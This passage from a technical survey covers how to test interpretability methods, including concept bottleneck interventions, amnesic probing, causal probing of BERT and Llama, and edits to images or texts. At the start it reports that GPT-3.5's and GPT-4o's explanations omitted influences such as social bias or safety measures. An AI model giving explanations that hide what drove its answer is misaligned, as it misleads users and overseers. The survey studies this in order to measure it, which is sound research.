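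A correlation can also be high when the explanations omit something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and the explanations mentioned it only 2% of the time. The score is also insensitive to scale. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the explanations mentioned them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, the correlation would be 1. Matton and colleagues therefore report which kinds of concepts the explanations omit. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety measures. A user might reasonably consider hiding social bias worse, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher.

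Other work intervenes on the stated reasoning itself. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a counterfactual line of reasoning and lets the model continue. The model counts as faithful if its reasoning and answer agree with each other both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes the position they support. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not what the reasoning depends on. In the nursing example, a model could pass by always choosing the candidate its reasoning favours, even if that reasoning always favoured the woman.

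*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal concepts that are active when a model answers directly with those that are active when it reasons step by step. It then removes the shared concepts and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. The drop varies considerably with depth and is largest in the middle-to-late layers. The degree of overlap between the two sets of concepts did not reliably predict the size of the drop.

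## Intervening on the model's features instead of on the world

A tester can also change a feature directly, without changing the image. A bottleneck model's output is f(g(x)), where the encoder g computes features from the image x and the label predictor f computes the label from those features. Changing a world factor, such as an object's position, therefore tests g and f together. Overwriting g(x) with a value m makes the output f(m) whatever the image shows, so it tests only f.

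In the two-factor example, the obvious edit is to replace M with the true shape S. If M = S + 0.5P′, this also removes the shading P′, so a changed output can be a sign that the label predictor was using the leak. But the output can also change because the feature gave the wrong shape. The table shows both cases for models whose task is to recognise squares. All the features are named "shape", including P, which is the position.

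| Feature | Label predictor | Accuracy before overwriting | Accuracy after overwriting | Outputs that overwriting changes | Change in share of positive outputs when objects move from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | shape | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| S + 0.5P′ | shape | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| S + 0.5P′ | shading | 74% | 50% | 50% | 0.6 |
| P | shape | 90% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| S, but wrong in a random tenth of images | shape | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0 |

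Moving the objects can distinguish the feature that measures position from the one that measures shape with occasional random errors, which overwriting cannot do. Moving them reverses every output of the model whose feature measures position and has no systematic effect on the model whose feature measures shape.

The result also depends on which number the tester writes into a feature. For the leaky feature, both 1 and 1.5 mean "square". Writing 1 for squares leaves the shading predictor with 50% accuracy, because 1 is the value for a square without the shading, while writing 1.5 raises its accuracy to 100%.

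### Correcting concepts one at a time

Concept interventions began as a way for users to correct a bottleneck model. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can overwrite that feature, and the label predictor then recomputes the severity of the arthritis. To test how well this works, developers correct a random subset of the model's predicted concepts for each test image, measure task accuracy, and repeat with larger subsets. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and ends at its accuracy when every concept is correct.

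Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a single quantity, *intervenability*:

Intervenability = E[ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

L is the loss on the task, y is the true label and c′ is the edited set of concept values. The average is over the test data and the tester's chosen edits. If L is the error rate, intervenability is the gain in accuracy, which is 0, 0, −0.24, 0.10 and 0.10 for the five rows of the table. A model with perfect features scores 0 because there is nothing to correct. When the edits set concepts to their correct values, a high score requires a label predictor that uses the concepts and an encoder that gets some of them wrong.

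If each feature is a single number, the accuracy at the end of the curve does not depend on the encoder, even if the encoder outputs random noise. By that point the tester has overwritten every feature, so the accuracy is that of f on the true concepts.

Laguna and colleagues also intervene on ordinary networks that have no concept features. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at an intermediate layer. For a given edit, they then look for new activations z′ that minimise

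λ · L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe's reading match the chosen concepts, and the second keeps the activations close to the originals. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Unlike overwriting a single-number feature, this edit may leave leaked information in place, because it changes the activations only as much as needed.

Correcting a model's concepts does not always improve its predictions. Laguna and colleagues tested several kinds of model on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. The task was to predict whether there was any finding, and the concepts were 13 other attributes from radiologists' reports. Correcting concepts did not improve an ordinary network. For a *post-hoc* bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts from a finished network's activations and the label from those predictions, corrections had no effect or made the results worse.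 The same happened on artificial data with an incomplete concept set, which lacks information needed to predict the label.

They suggest that leakage may be responsible. The shading predictor shows how this could happen, since replacing the feature with the true shape deletes information that the predictor needs. The scores without interventions are also consistent with leakage. The post-hoc model predicted the X-ray label better than the standard bottleneck model (AUC 0.80 against 0.77), although its concept predictions were worse (0.71 against 0.74). But a label predictor trained on uncertain concept values may also do badly when given exact ones, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

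### Writing in the wrong concepts

Testers can also overwrite the features with values they know to be wrong. If the label predictor relies on the stated concepts, this should ruin its accuracy. In *Towards More Holistic Interpretability*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) compare the effects of correct and wrong values on three models: the standard bottleneck model; the *concept embedding model* (CEM), whose features are vectors; and their own design, LDCBM, which trains the network's image filters to form groups that respond to similar patterns.

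The first version of the paper gives figures for the ends of the curves. On the bird images, the standard model starts at about 60% accuracy, approaches 100% when every concept is correct and drops to nearly 0% when every concept is wrong. The CEM responds much less. On AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, it starts at 76%, rises only to 80% with every concept correct and falls only to 56% with every concept wrong.

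A score of 56% among 50 species means that the CEM's label predictor gets a lot of information from something other than the stated concept values. It can do this because a CEM computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention only selects between them, so the label predictor still receives a vector that depends on the image. But the extra information in that vector need not be about nuisance factors. The vector for "no stripes" could still contain information about the animal's stripes, in which case the label predictor would be using the concept that the tester tried to overwrite.

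The 2026 revision of the paper relates these responses to what it calls *concept integrity*. Huang and colleagues sort the filters into groups and compute two scores from the correlations between filters and concept labels. Group coherence (GC) is high if the filters in a group mainly follow the same concept. Concept coverage (CC) is high if most of the filters that follow a concept are in one group. The integrity score is √(GC × CC). On the bird images, the score is about 0.50 for the standard model, 0.36 for the CEM and 0.62 for LDCBM, even though all three predict the concepts with 91% to 92% accuracy.

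LDCBM gains almost as much as the standard model from correct values and loses more than the CEM from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less information bypasses the concepts, but they warn that the result is not a direct causal measurement of leakage. The warning is justified because, in the two-factor example, the shape predictor has 100% accuracy after an edit to the correct shape and 0% after an edit to the wrong one, even when the feature it normally receives is the object's position. Each curve also comes from a single training run, and the integrity scores are based on correlations in natural data.

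Huang and colleagues also changed the images themselves by masking the backgrounds in AwA2. Task accuracy fell from 77% to 37% for the CEM, from 75% to 45% for the standard model and from 76% to 54% for LDCBM. Masking is closer to an intervention on a nuisance factor, and it involves the encoder. Concept accuracy fell by only about three percentage points in each model. The label predictors may have been using background information in the features, but a three-point drop also means two or three more errors per image among 85 attributes, which may be enough to change the predicted species. Images without backgrounds are also unlike ordinary training data, so some of the loss in task accuracy may be unrelated to leakage.

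### Erasing a property

Another approach is to remove a property from the model's internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this for BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, testing the model on predicting words from their context. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important that property was for the model's task.

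Their erasure method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to read the property from the model's vectors and then removes the direction that the classifier used. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each vector h becomes

h′ = h − (w · h)w

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the model's features, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this with new classifiers until they can no longer predict the property. If the model's accuracy then drops, that is supposed to show that the model was using the property.

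The two-factor example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the encoder stores the shape and the shading as two separate numbers, (S, P′), and the label predictor calls an image a square if the first number is above 0.5. It ignores the shading completely. A tester now wants to erase the position using *Mean Projection*, a simpler method that removes the direction between the average vectors of the two classes. In the illustrators' images, the average is (0.9, 0.8) for objects on the right and (0.1, 0.2) for objects on the left. The difference is (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. After the projection, the first number is

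S′ = 0.36S − 0.48P′

This is never above 0.5, so the label predictor no longer identifies any squares and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The tester would wrongly conclude that the predictor had been using the position.

The erasure also removed too little. The vectors still take four different values, one for each combination of shape and shading, so a nonlinear probe can recover both and predict the position as accurately as before. If a fair coin had set the position before the tester computed the averages, the difference between the averages would have been (0, 0.6), and the projection would have deleted the shading and left the shape unchanged.

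Amnesic probing includes two controls for damage to information other than the target property. The first removes the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than removing the property. The second gives the model the correct values of the property again, which should restore its accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the original study with these controls and compared INLP with Mean Projection and with LEACE, a method that provably removes all information a linear probe could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each method erased each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy without erasure was 94.1%.

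| Method | After erasing the property | After removing random directions | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the drop to 8.7% is not evidence that BERT used grammatical relations. INLP removed 779 directions, whereas the other two methods removed 41. In the original study, removing this property did more damage than removing random directions (7.1% against 12.3%), but the random removal was so damaging that the comparison was weak.

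Mean Projection and LEACE pass both controls, and they give a much smaller estimate of the property's importance. But a random direction is a weak control for the problem in the two-factor example. Removing a random direction would usually damage the shape less than removing (0.8, 0.6), because (0.8, 0.6) points mostly along the shape. Giving back the position would also restore much of the accuracy, because position predicts shape in 90% of the images.

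### Measuring the collateral damage

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how an edit changes the model's internal state before they look at the output. They train *validation probes*, which play no part in making the edit, to read the target property and another property that should stay the same. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changes the target. *Selectivity* measures how little it changes the other property (Hewitt and Liang use the word differently). *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores badly despite perfect selectivity.

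When an edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural" after the edit. When an edit is meant to erase the property, completeness is 1 only if the probe assigns every value the same probability. If the probe assigns 90% to one of two values, completeness is 0.9 if that value was the target and 0.2 if the aim was erasure.

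They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the model has to choose the verb form. The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys" in this case. These are results for four of the methods at BERT's final layer:

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
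|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switch the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switch the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erase the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erase the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector to the other side of their boundaries, so the difference between the two comes from the aim of the edit. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. The erased vectors therefore match no possible input, and a validation probe may give confident but meaningless answers for them. If so, BERT may be unable to read the number despite a completeness of 0.33, but the tester cannot confirm the erasure.

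FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, damaged the other property much more than AlterRep did. Nonlinear methods of this kind were still the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, though no method was reliable in every layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that, in general, more powerful edits may be more complete but also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the target property.

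In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to two other language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Using natural sentences from Wikipedia, they again changed the subject's number and checked whether the number of a nearby noun stayed the same. AlterRep had a completeness of at least 0.95 on both models, but its selectivity was only 0.65 on Llama and 0.32 on Pythia. Their own method, HDMI, had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81 on Llama, and 0.93 and 0.85 on Pythia.

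HDMI makes the edit without a probe, by moving the model's final internal state in the direction that raises the score of the desired verb form, such as "are", relative to the original one, such as "is". This is useful for controlling the output. But it is close to circular as a test of whether the model uses the subject's number, because the edit directly targets the verb and could change it regardless of what originally determined the model's verb.

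Good selectivity for one property also doesn't show good selectivity for others. Khorasani and colleagues ran further tests on artificial sentences, where the property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition. In some of these tests, all four methods had perfect selectivity on both models. We would expect this if the sentences contained no prepositions, since there would be nothing to disturb.

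### Swapping features between inputs

An *interchange intervention* avoids made-up feature values by copying a value that the model computed for another input. Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a particular part, and then adds the third. To test this, we run the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, that part holds 4 in the first run and 9 in the second. Copying its state from the second run into the first should then change the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.

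The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. If the output and the prediction agree for all inputs, the hypothesis is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler causal model whose variables play the same roles as parts of the network. A network can give the right answer for every ordinary input and still fail some swaps, because it reaches the answers in a different way than the hypothesis describes.

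Erasure tests whether the model needs a property, whereas an interchange intervention tests a claim about where the model stores a variable and how it uses it. Invariance to nuisance factors is a separate claim that can hold even when the claim about storage and use is false. Suppose a network stores the shape in two places and its label predictor reads only the second. The network's output is invariant to position, but the hypothesis that the network uses the first copy fails, because swapping that copy doesn't change the output.

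Conversely, a causal abstraction can hold even if the feature leaks. Take the hypothesis "the feature stores the shape, and the output is positive if the shape is a square". The shape predictor passes every swap of the leaky feature S + 0.5P′, because it ignores the 0.5P′ term that the swap also copies. If the hypothesis holds for every possible image, the feature can still depend on position, but the output cannot, since under the hypothesis it depends only on shape.

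In practice, testers try only a sample of swaps. If every square in the sample has the shading and no ellipse does, the shading predictor passes too. It is better to swap the feature between two images with the same shape but different positions, such as a square on the left and a square on the right. Under the hypothesis, these swaps should not change the output. The shape predictor's output never changes, but the shading predictor's output changes in 68% of them.

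This test combines both kinds of intervention. An editor moves the object, and the tester then transfers a single feature. Moving the object can show that position affects the output, but in a model with many features it can't show which feature carries the effect. Transferring features one at a time can help find that feature, although several features may have an effect only when transferred together.

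## The assumptions, and how the interventions are carried out

IRS and Λ describe what happens when someone sets the nuisance factors. A tester can do this by rendering new images in a simulator, collecting new data with the factors randomised, reweighting existing data, or editing existing images or texts. Each method depends on assumptions, and if an assumption fails, a leaky feature may pass the test or a pure one may fail it.

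### Estimating an intervention from existing images

Reweighting needs no new images. Let V be the factor that the tester wants to set and R all the other generative factors. Suter and colleagues prove that, if no generative factor causes another,

p(x | do(V = v)) = Σ p(x | v, r) · p(r), summed over the values r of R

This *adjustment formula* weights each combination r of the other factors by p(r), its share of the whole dataset. Conditioning would instead weight it by p(r | v), its share of the images with V = v.

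In the two-factor example, the pure feature M = S averages 0.9 over images with the object on the right and 0.1 over images with it on the left, a difference of 0.8. To adjust for shape, we average the feature separately over squares and ellipses on each side, then weight the two shapes equally, because each makes up half of all images. The feature averages 1 for squares and 0 for ellipses on both sides, so both adjusted averages are 0.5 and the difference is 0. For the leaky feature M = S + 0.5P′, the difference falls from 1.1 to 0.3, which is the real effect that position has on the feature through the shading.

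The tester gives each image a weight of p(r) / (N · p(v, r)), where N is the number of images. In 1,000 of the illustrators' images, about 450 show a square on the right and 50 show an ellipse on the right. To estimate the effect of do(P = 1), the tester gives each of these squares a weight of 1/900 and each of these ellipses a weight of 1/100, so each ellipse counts nine times as much as each square.

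Suter and colleagues use such weights in an algorithm that estimates EMPIDA:

1. Run the encoder on every image and count how often each combination of factors occurs.
2. Group the images by concept value.
3. Compute the weighted average of the feature in each group. This is the baseline.
4. Split each group by nuisance value, compute the weighted average in each part, and keep the largest distance from the baseline.
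5. Average these largest distances over the groups, weighting each group by its share of the images.

For the leaky feature, the 450 squares on the right average 1.4 and the 50 squares on the left average 1.1. The unweighted average of all 500 is 1.37, but the weights bring the baseline down to 1.25, which is 0.15 from each side's average. The ellipses give the same distances, so the algorithm returns 0.15, the value we calculated earlier from the full causal model. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of images.

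### Factors that cause each other

The adjustment formula uses the overall frequencies p(r) because it assumes that setting V does not change the other factors. Marconato and colleagues give heated metal as a counterexample, since the metal's temperature affects its colour.

Suppose half of the pieces of metal in a workshop are hot. Of the hot pieces, 90% are orange because they glow, and 10% of the cold pieces are orange because someone painted them. A feature named "temperature" is 1 for hot pieces and 0 for cold ones, plus 0.5 if the piece is orange. Heating a piece turns it orange 90% of the time, so the correct baseline for hot pieces is 1.45. A hot piece that is not orange has a value of 1, so the worst-case movement is 0.45. The adjustment formula instead uses the share of all pieces that are orange, which is half. This gives a baseline of 1.25 and a movement of 0.25, which understates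 the leak.

The opposite error occurs if colour is the concept and temperature is the nuisance factor. To measure Λ, the tester sets the temperature but not the colour. If the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to heat each piece, most of the heated pieces turn orange. A feature that measures colour perfectly can therefore predict the temperature with 90% accuracy, and Λ is 0.531 bits even though the feature doesn't leak.

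The tester can avoid this false alarm by setting both factors. If the tester chooses the colour by flipping a second coin, the colour feature predicts the temperature with only 50% accuracy and Λ is 0.

Marconato and colleagues also give a *block-wise* version of their definition that allows for causal links. It sorts the factors and features into blocks, and each block of features must depend on a single block of factors. Features within a block can mix, as when a model describes an object's position by an angle and a distance. In the metal example, two features give the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a third gives the colour. Heating the metal changes all three, which is correct because the colour really changes. If the experimenter also sets the colour, heating changes only the two temperature features.

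Merging temperature and colour into one block would make the second intervention unnecessary, but a "temperature" feature that responds to orange paint would then pass the test. Keeping the blocks separate is harder in practice, because the tester needs images of cold orange metal and of hot metal that doesn't glow. The tester can paint metal to get the first, but the second may have to come from a simulator or an image editor.

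### Factors that nobody recorded

Adjustment can correct only for recorded factors. If nobody had recorded the shapes in the illustrators' images, the tester could not have removed the 0.8 difference between right and left.

If just 10% of the shape labels, chosen at random, are wrong, much of this difference remains after adjustment, at 0.49 for the pure feature. Squares are so common on the right that half of the shapes labelled as ellipses there are really squares, compared with about 1% on the left.

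Missing factors also distort estimates of how strongly a concept affects a model's output. Suppose a model scores a restaurant review as 2 × food + service, where the two ratings each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If nobody recorded the service rating, a linear regression gives food a weight of 2.6 instead of 2, because good food usually comes with good service.

Gao and Chen (2024) try to correct for this in *MCCE*. They take the internal state of the model they want to explain, remove everything that a linear function of the recorded concepts can predict, and add the remainder to the regression as "pseudo-concepts". They tested the method on the CEBaB restaurant reviews, hiding one or two of the four aspects. For BERT, a similar method without pseudo-concepts had an error of 1.10 with one aspect hidden and 1.29 with two. MCCE's errors were 0.99 and 1.02.

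However, the pseudo-concepts cannot correct the weights of the recorded concepts. In least-squares regression, adding variables orthogonal to the existing ones leaves the existing weights unchanged, and MCCE constructs its pseudo-concepts to be orthogonal to the recorded concepts. In the example above, the pseudo-concept would be the part of service that food does not predict. Adding it lets the regression reproduce the model's score exactly, but the weight of food stays at 2.6.

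A more likely reason for the lower errors is that MCCE fits individual reviews better. To estimate an effect, it predicts the output for the changed review and subtracts the model's actual output for the original. Any error in fitting the original review therefore adds to the error of the estimate, and the pseudo-concepts reduce this fitting error. Gao and Chen tested MCCE on only one dataset, so it is also unclear how far the improvement generalises.

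Almudévar and Ortega point out that labels for nuisance factors are seldom available. Their minimality metric doesn't need these labels, because a feature with no information about the image beyond its concept cannot contain information about any nuisance factor, labeled or not. If a feature does contain nuisance information, the metric doesn't identify which factor it comes from.

With texts, a tester can also describe everything other than the concept in more detail. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) relates the bias from omitted variables to two properties of such a description, *fidelity* and *overlap*, which trade off against each other. A richer description leaves out less of the text but makes it harder to find texts that differ in the concept and match in everything else.

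### Combinations that never occur

The rare combinations in the two-factor example are squares on the left and ellipses on the right. Each appears in about 50 of 1,000 images. If shape and position agreed in 99% of the images instead of 90%, each would appear in about 5, and the estimates would depend heavily on those few images. If shape and position always agreed, neither combination would appear, and the data would contain no evidence about what the encoder does with a square on the left.

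The algorithm gives no warning about this, because it visits only the combinations in the data. Suppose every square is on the right and every ellipse on the left. The baseline for squares and the average for squares on the right then come from the same images. If the tester scales the weights to add up to 1, the two averages are equal and the distance is 0. This happens with any feature, so even a feature that measures only position gets a perfect IRS of 1.

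Without this scaling, the opposite error occurs. The weights for the squares add up to only 0.5, because no square has the position that accounts for the other half of the images. The pure feature's baseline for squares is then 0.5 instead of 1, so the feature seems to move by 0.5 although it doesn't respond to position. Before running the algorithm, a tester should therefore check that every combination occurs.

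Suter and colleagues' 3D printer has the same limitation if it never prints red spheres. Reweighting its output cannot show how a feature responds to a red sphere, but painting a sphere red can.

The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors. Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations. Suter and colleagues report that the estimates usually work well when the fixed group and the varied group each contain one to three factors. A tester can merge values to reduce the number of combinations, for example by replacing 32 horizontal positions with "left" and "right", but this makes the score less sensitive. If a feature rises from 0 to 1 across the left half of the image and again across the right half, its average is the same in both halves, and the score does not detect the leak.

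### Edits with side effects

An edit that moves an object must not change its shape. Suppose an image-editing model turns 20% of ellipses into squares when it moves them to the right. The pure feature's average over the images still counted as ellipses then rises from 0 to 0.2, a larger change than the 0.15 that position causes in the leaky feature.

Errors like this are common in generated images. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes that when image generators pick up spurious correlations, changing one attribute often changes others that should have stayed the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. To edit a photograph, a diffusion model works backwards to the noise that would have produced it, changes an attribute such as "smiling", and generates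 the image again from the same noise.

The change is often too weak, so users apply *guidance*, which makes the image show the requested attributes more strongly. Standard guidance applies the same strength to all attributes, including those the user wants to keep. In one of the paper's examples, making a woman smile also makes her look older and gives her glasses. In another, changing breast density in a mammogram adds circular skin markers.

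Xia and colleagues use separate guidance strengths for the attributes that should change and those that should not. To measure side effects, they trained classifiers to recognise each attribute and compared their AUC with and without extra guidance. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points with standard guidance, 9.0 and 5.7 points with two earlier methods, and 0.6 points with separate strengths. The classifiers cover only the attributes the experimenters listed, so they would not detect the glasses. The method also requires the user to know in advance which attributes the change should affect.

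Interventions on text can also change more than intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measure how attributes such as sentiment affect a *reward model*, which scores a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. They have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment, but it also tends to correct typos. They therefore have it rewrite the result back to the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites.

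For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and takes off 1 point for typos. A negative response with typos scores −1. The first rewrite is positive and has no typos, so it scores 2, and sentiment appears to be worth 3 points. The second rewrite is negative and still has no typos, so it scores 0. The two rewrites differ by 2 points, which is the correct value for sentiment.

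Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of everything else. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the reward model penalised typos only in positive responses. The two rewrites would still differ by 2 points, but changing the sentiment of the original response while keeping its typos would raise its score by only 1 point.

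The method does not require a list of the side effects, so it can also correct for changes that nobody recorded. The proof does not depend on the score being a reward. A tester could replace the reward with a feature and the sentiment with a nuisance factor.

Rewriting twice can also reveal side effects. If the rewrites change only the sentiment, the second should return the scores to their original values, but it did not in the data that Reber and colleagues examined. Xia and colleagues also reverse their edits and measure how well they recover the original image. Neither check detects a side effect that the second edit undoes. For example, if a rewriter always makes positive responses long and negative ones short, a short negative response becomes long and positive, then short and negative again. Its score returns to its original value, but the measured effect of sentiment includes the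 effect of length.

An edit can also change too little. Matton and colleagues warn that removing a person's race from a question may have no effect if the language model can infer it from the person's name. They consider replacing the race safer, because the model can use the new value directly, and suggest that future work change race and name together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that their method produces some inconsistent questions, because it changes one concept without changing those that correlate with it. For example, a question might describe a six-year-old who has retired. The model might react to the contradiction instead of the age.

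### Images unlike the training data

Even a perfect edit can produce an image unlike anything the encoder saw in training, as in the dSprites experiment with shapes near the corners. Marconato and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained to separate factors often fail to separate them even when the same factors just appear in new combinations.

In such cases a low IRS is ambiguous. The feature may respond to position in ordinary images, which would make explanations of everyday predictions misleading, or it may respond to position only in images that the model will never receive. Because IRS uses the worst case, a single unrealistic position can determine the result for a concept value.

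A tester can distinguish the two cases by reporting separate scores for combinations that occur in natural data and those that don't. In the two-factor example, squares on the left make up 5% of the illustrators' images, so the encoder has seen them. If a feature gives a different value for squares on the left in these unedited images, unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the difference.

Edited images may also contain traces of the editing itself. As a control, the tester can run the editor without changing any attribute and measure how much the feature's value changes. If it changes by 0.1 when the editor only reproduces the image, a change of 0.12 when the editor moves the object is weak evidence of a leak. RATE includes this control because it compares texts that have both been through the rewriter.

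### Labels that mean something else

A dataset may record a different property from the one people have in mind when they read a concept's name. Marconato and colleagues distinguish generative factors, which cause the image, from the concepts people use. For example, a colour-blind person may not see a difference between two colours, even though that difference helps cause the image. The biological processes that make an apple look ripe also help cause its image, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by the apple's redness.

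The test can give a misleading result when the tester holds the wrong property fixed. Suppose a dataset records "size" as a scale setting, and at the same setting a square covers 100 pixels and an ellipse covers 60. Most people would say the square is larger. A "size" feature that measures pixel count matches that judgment, but it fails the test because it changes when the tester changes the shape at a fixed setting. A feature that measures the scale setting passes, but it misleads a user who assumes it measures area.

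In a text experiment, the instruction to the rewriter partly defines the concept. Reber and colleagues give the example of asking for a "more helpful" response, with or without specifying that it should add relevant information or clarification. The two instructions can produce different changes, so the measured effect of "helpfulness" depends on the wording.

### Weak probes and small samples

Marconato and colleagues assume that the tester's predictor can represent any well-behaved function. Real probes often cannot, so chance-level performance does not prove that the feature is pure. Apart from sampling error, a probe's result on held-out images is only a lower bound on Λ.

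Even a good probe can also miss a leak if the test set is small. From the yes-or-no "square" feature that misses a fifth of the squares on the right, a probe can guess the side with 55% accuracy. With 100 test images, the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so a probe would often score as well on a feature with no leak. The tester needs about 400 images for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

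PIDA doesn't need a probe, but noise can make its worst case too large. Suppose a feature equals the shape plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and position has no effect on it. With ten images of each shape at each of the 1,024 positions in dSprites, every average has a standard error of about 0.03. The largest of the 1,024 errors is typically about 0.11, so the feature appears to move by that much. Suter and colleagues note that a single unusual image usually has little effect because PIDA compares averages, but that small datasets require special care. One precaution is to shuffle the position labels among images of the same shape and recalculate the score. The original score is evidence that position leaks into the feature only if it exceeds the shuffled score.

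### Choosing how to intervene

The four methods put different assumptions at risk:

| Method | Main advantage | Assumptions most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering from a simulator | The tester can produce every combination and keep everything else the same | The encoder works on these images, and the recorded factors match people's concepts |
| Randomised data collection | The images are real, and unrecorded factors balance out on average | Setting a factor changes only that factor, and every combination is possible |
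| Statistical adjustment | The tester can use existing, unaltered data | Factors don't cause each other, someone recorded all of them, and every combination occurs |
| Edited images or texts | The tester can see the effect on an individual input | The edit changes only its target, and the encoder works on edited inputs |

A simulator gives the most control because it can draw the same scene twice, changing only the position and keeping the random details the same. This shows how an individual output would have differed. But success on rendered images does not guarantee success on photographs. The programmer also chooses the factors, and these may not match how users think about the images.

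Randomised collection is the most reliable method for real images, provided that the tester can control the objects. Suter and colleagues mention robotics, where an experimenter often knows and can control the colour, shape and weight of the objects. A robot arm could place each object on the left or right according to a coin toss. In 1,000 images of the two-factor example, each combination of shape and side would then occur about 250 times, and the tester would not need to record the size or the material. Moving an object can still change other factors, such as how the light falls on it. The tester also cannot control some factors, such as a patient's age.

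When randomisation is impossible, adjustment and editing are both worth using because they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, nobody can randomise the density of a patient's breast tissue. A tester who wants to know whether density affects a "tumour" feature could adjust for the recorded factors in existing mammograms and also edit the density in individual images. If the adjusted estimate shows no effect but the edited images show a large one, the editing may have added skin markers, or the adjustment may have missed a factor that hides the effect. It is easier to start by checking the edited images for new markers.

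## Is freedom from leakage sufficient or necessary for a good explanation?

A feature can depend on its concept alone and still mislead everyone who reads it. dSprites contains objects of six sizes. Number them from 1, the smallest, to 6, the largest, and let a feature named "size" take these values:

| Size of the object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

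Leakage again means that a feature's distribution changes when someone sets other factors and holds the feature's own concept fixed. The scrambled feature doesn't leak, so its IRS is 1 and its Λ is 0. But a user who reads "size, value 6" will imagine the largest object, when the object is the second smallest. If the feature has a weight of 2, the user will also expect larger objects to score higher, although going from size 2 to size 3 lowers the score by 10.

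The feature's correlation with the true size is about −0.09, so any check of concept accuracy would reveal the scrambling. Scrambling is therefore mainly a risk for features that a model learns without concept labels, such as those of the autoencoders that Suter and colleagues scored, because people have to name these features after training. A feature that always outputs 0 is also free of leakage, but it carries no information, so it wouldn't be useful under any name.

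### Giving features their names

Marconato and colleagues describe naming a model's features as a game. A person has a display of the features and one knob for each generative factor they understand. Turning a knob sets that factor, so each turn is a do-operation. If turning the size knob changes only one number on the display, and that number rises steadily as the object grows, the person can call that feature "size".

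Their definition of *alignment* states when the game works. Each feature that appears in the explanation must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Gᵢ is a single factor that the person understands, Nⱼ is independent noise and μⱼ is the function that turns the two into the feature's value. While Gᵢ stays fixed, setting the other factors must not change the feature. As Gᵢ increases, the feature's average must either always rise or always fall. Every named factor needs at least one feature, and it may have several.

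Marconato and colleagues prove that the requirement about the other factors is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement because it adds the requirement about order. The scrambled feature, for example, is disentangled but not aligned.

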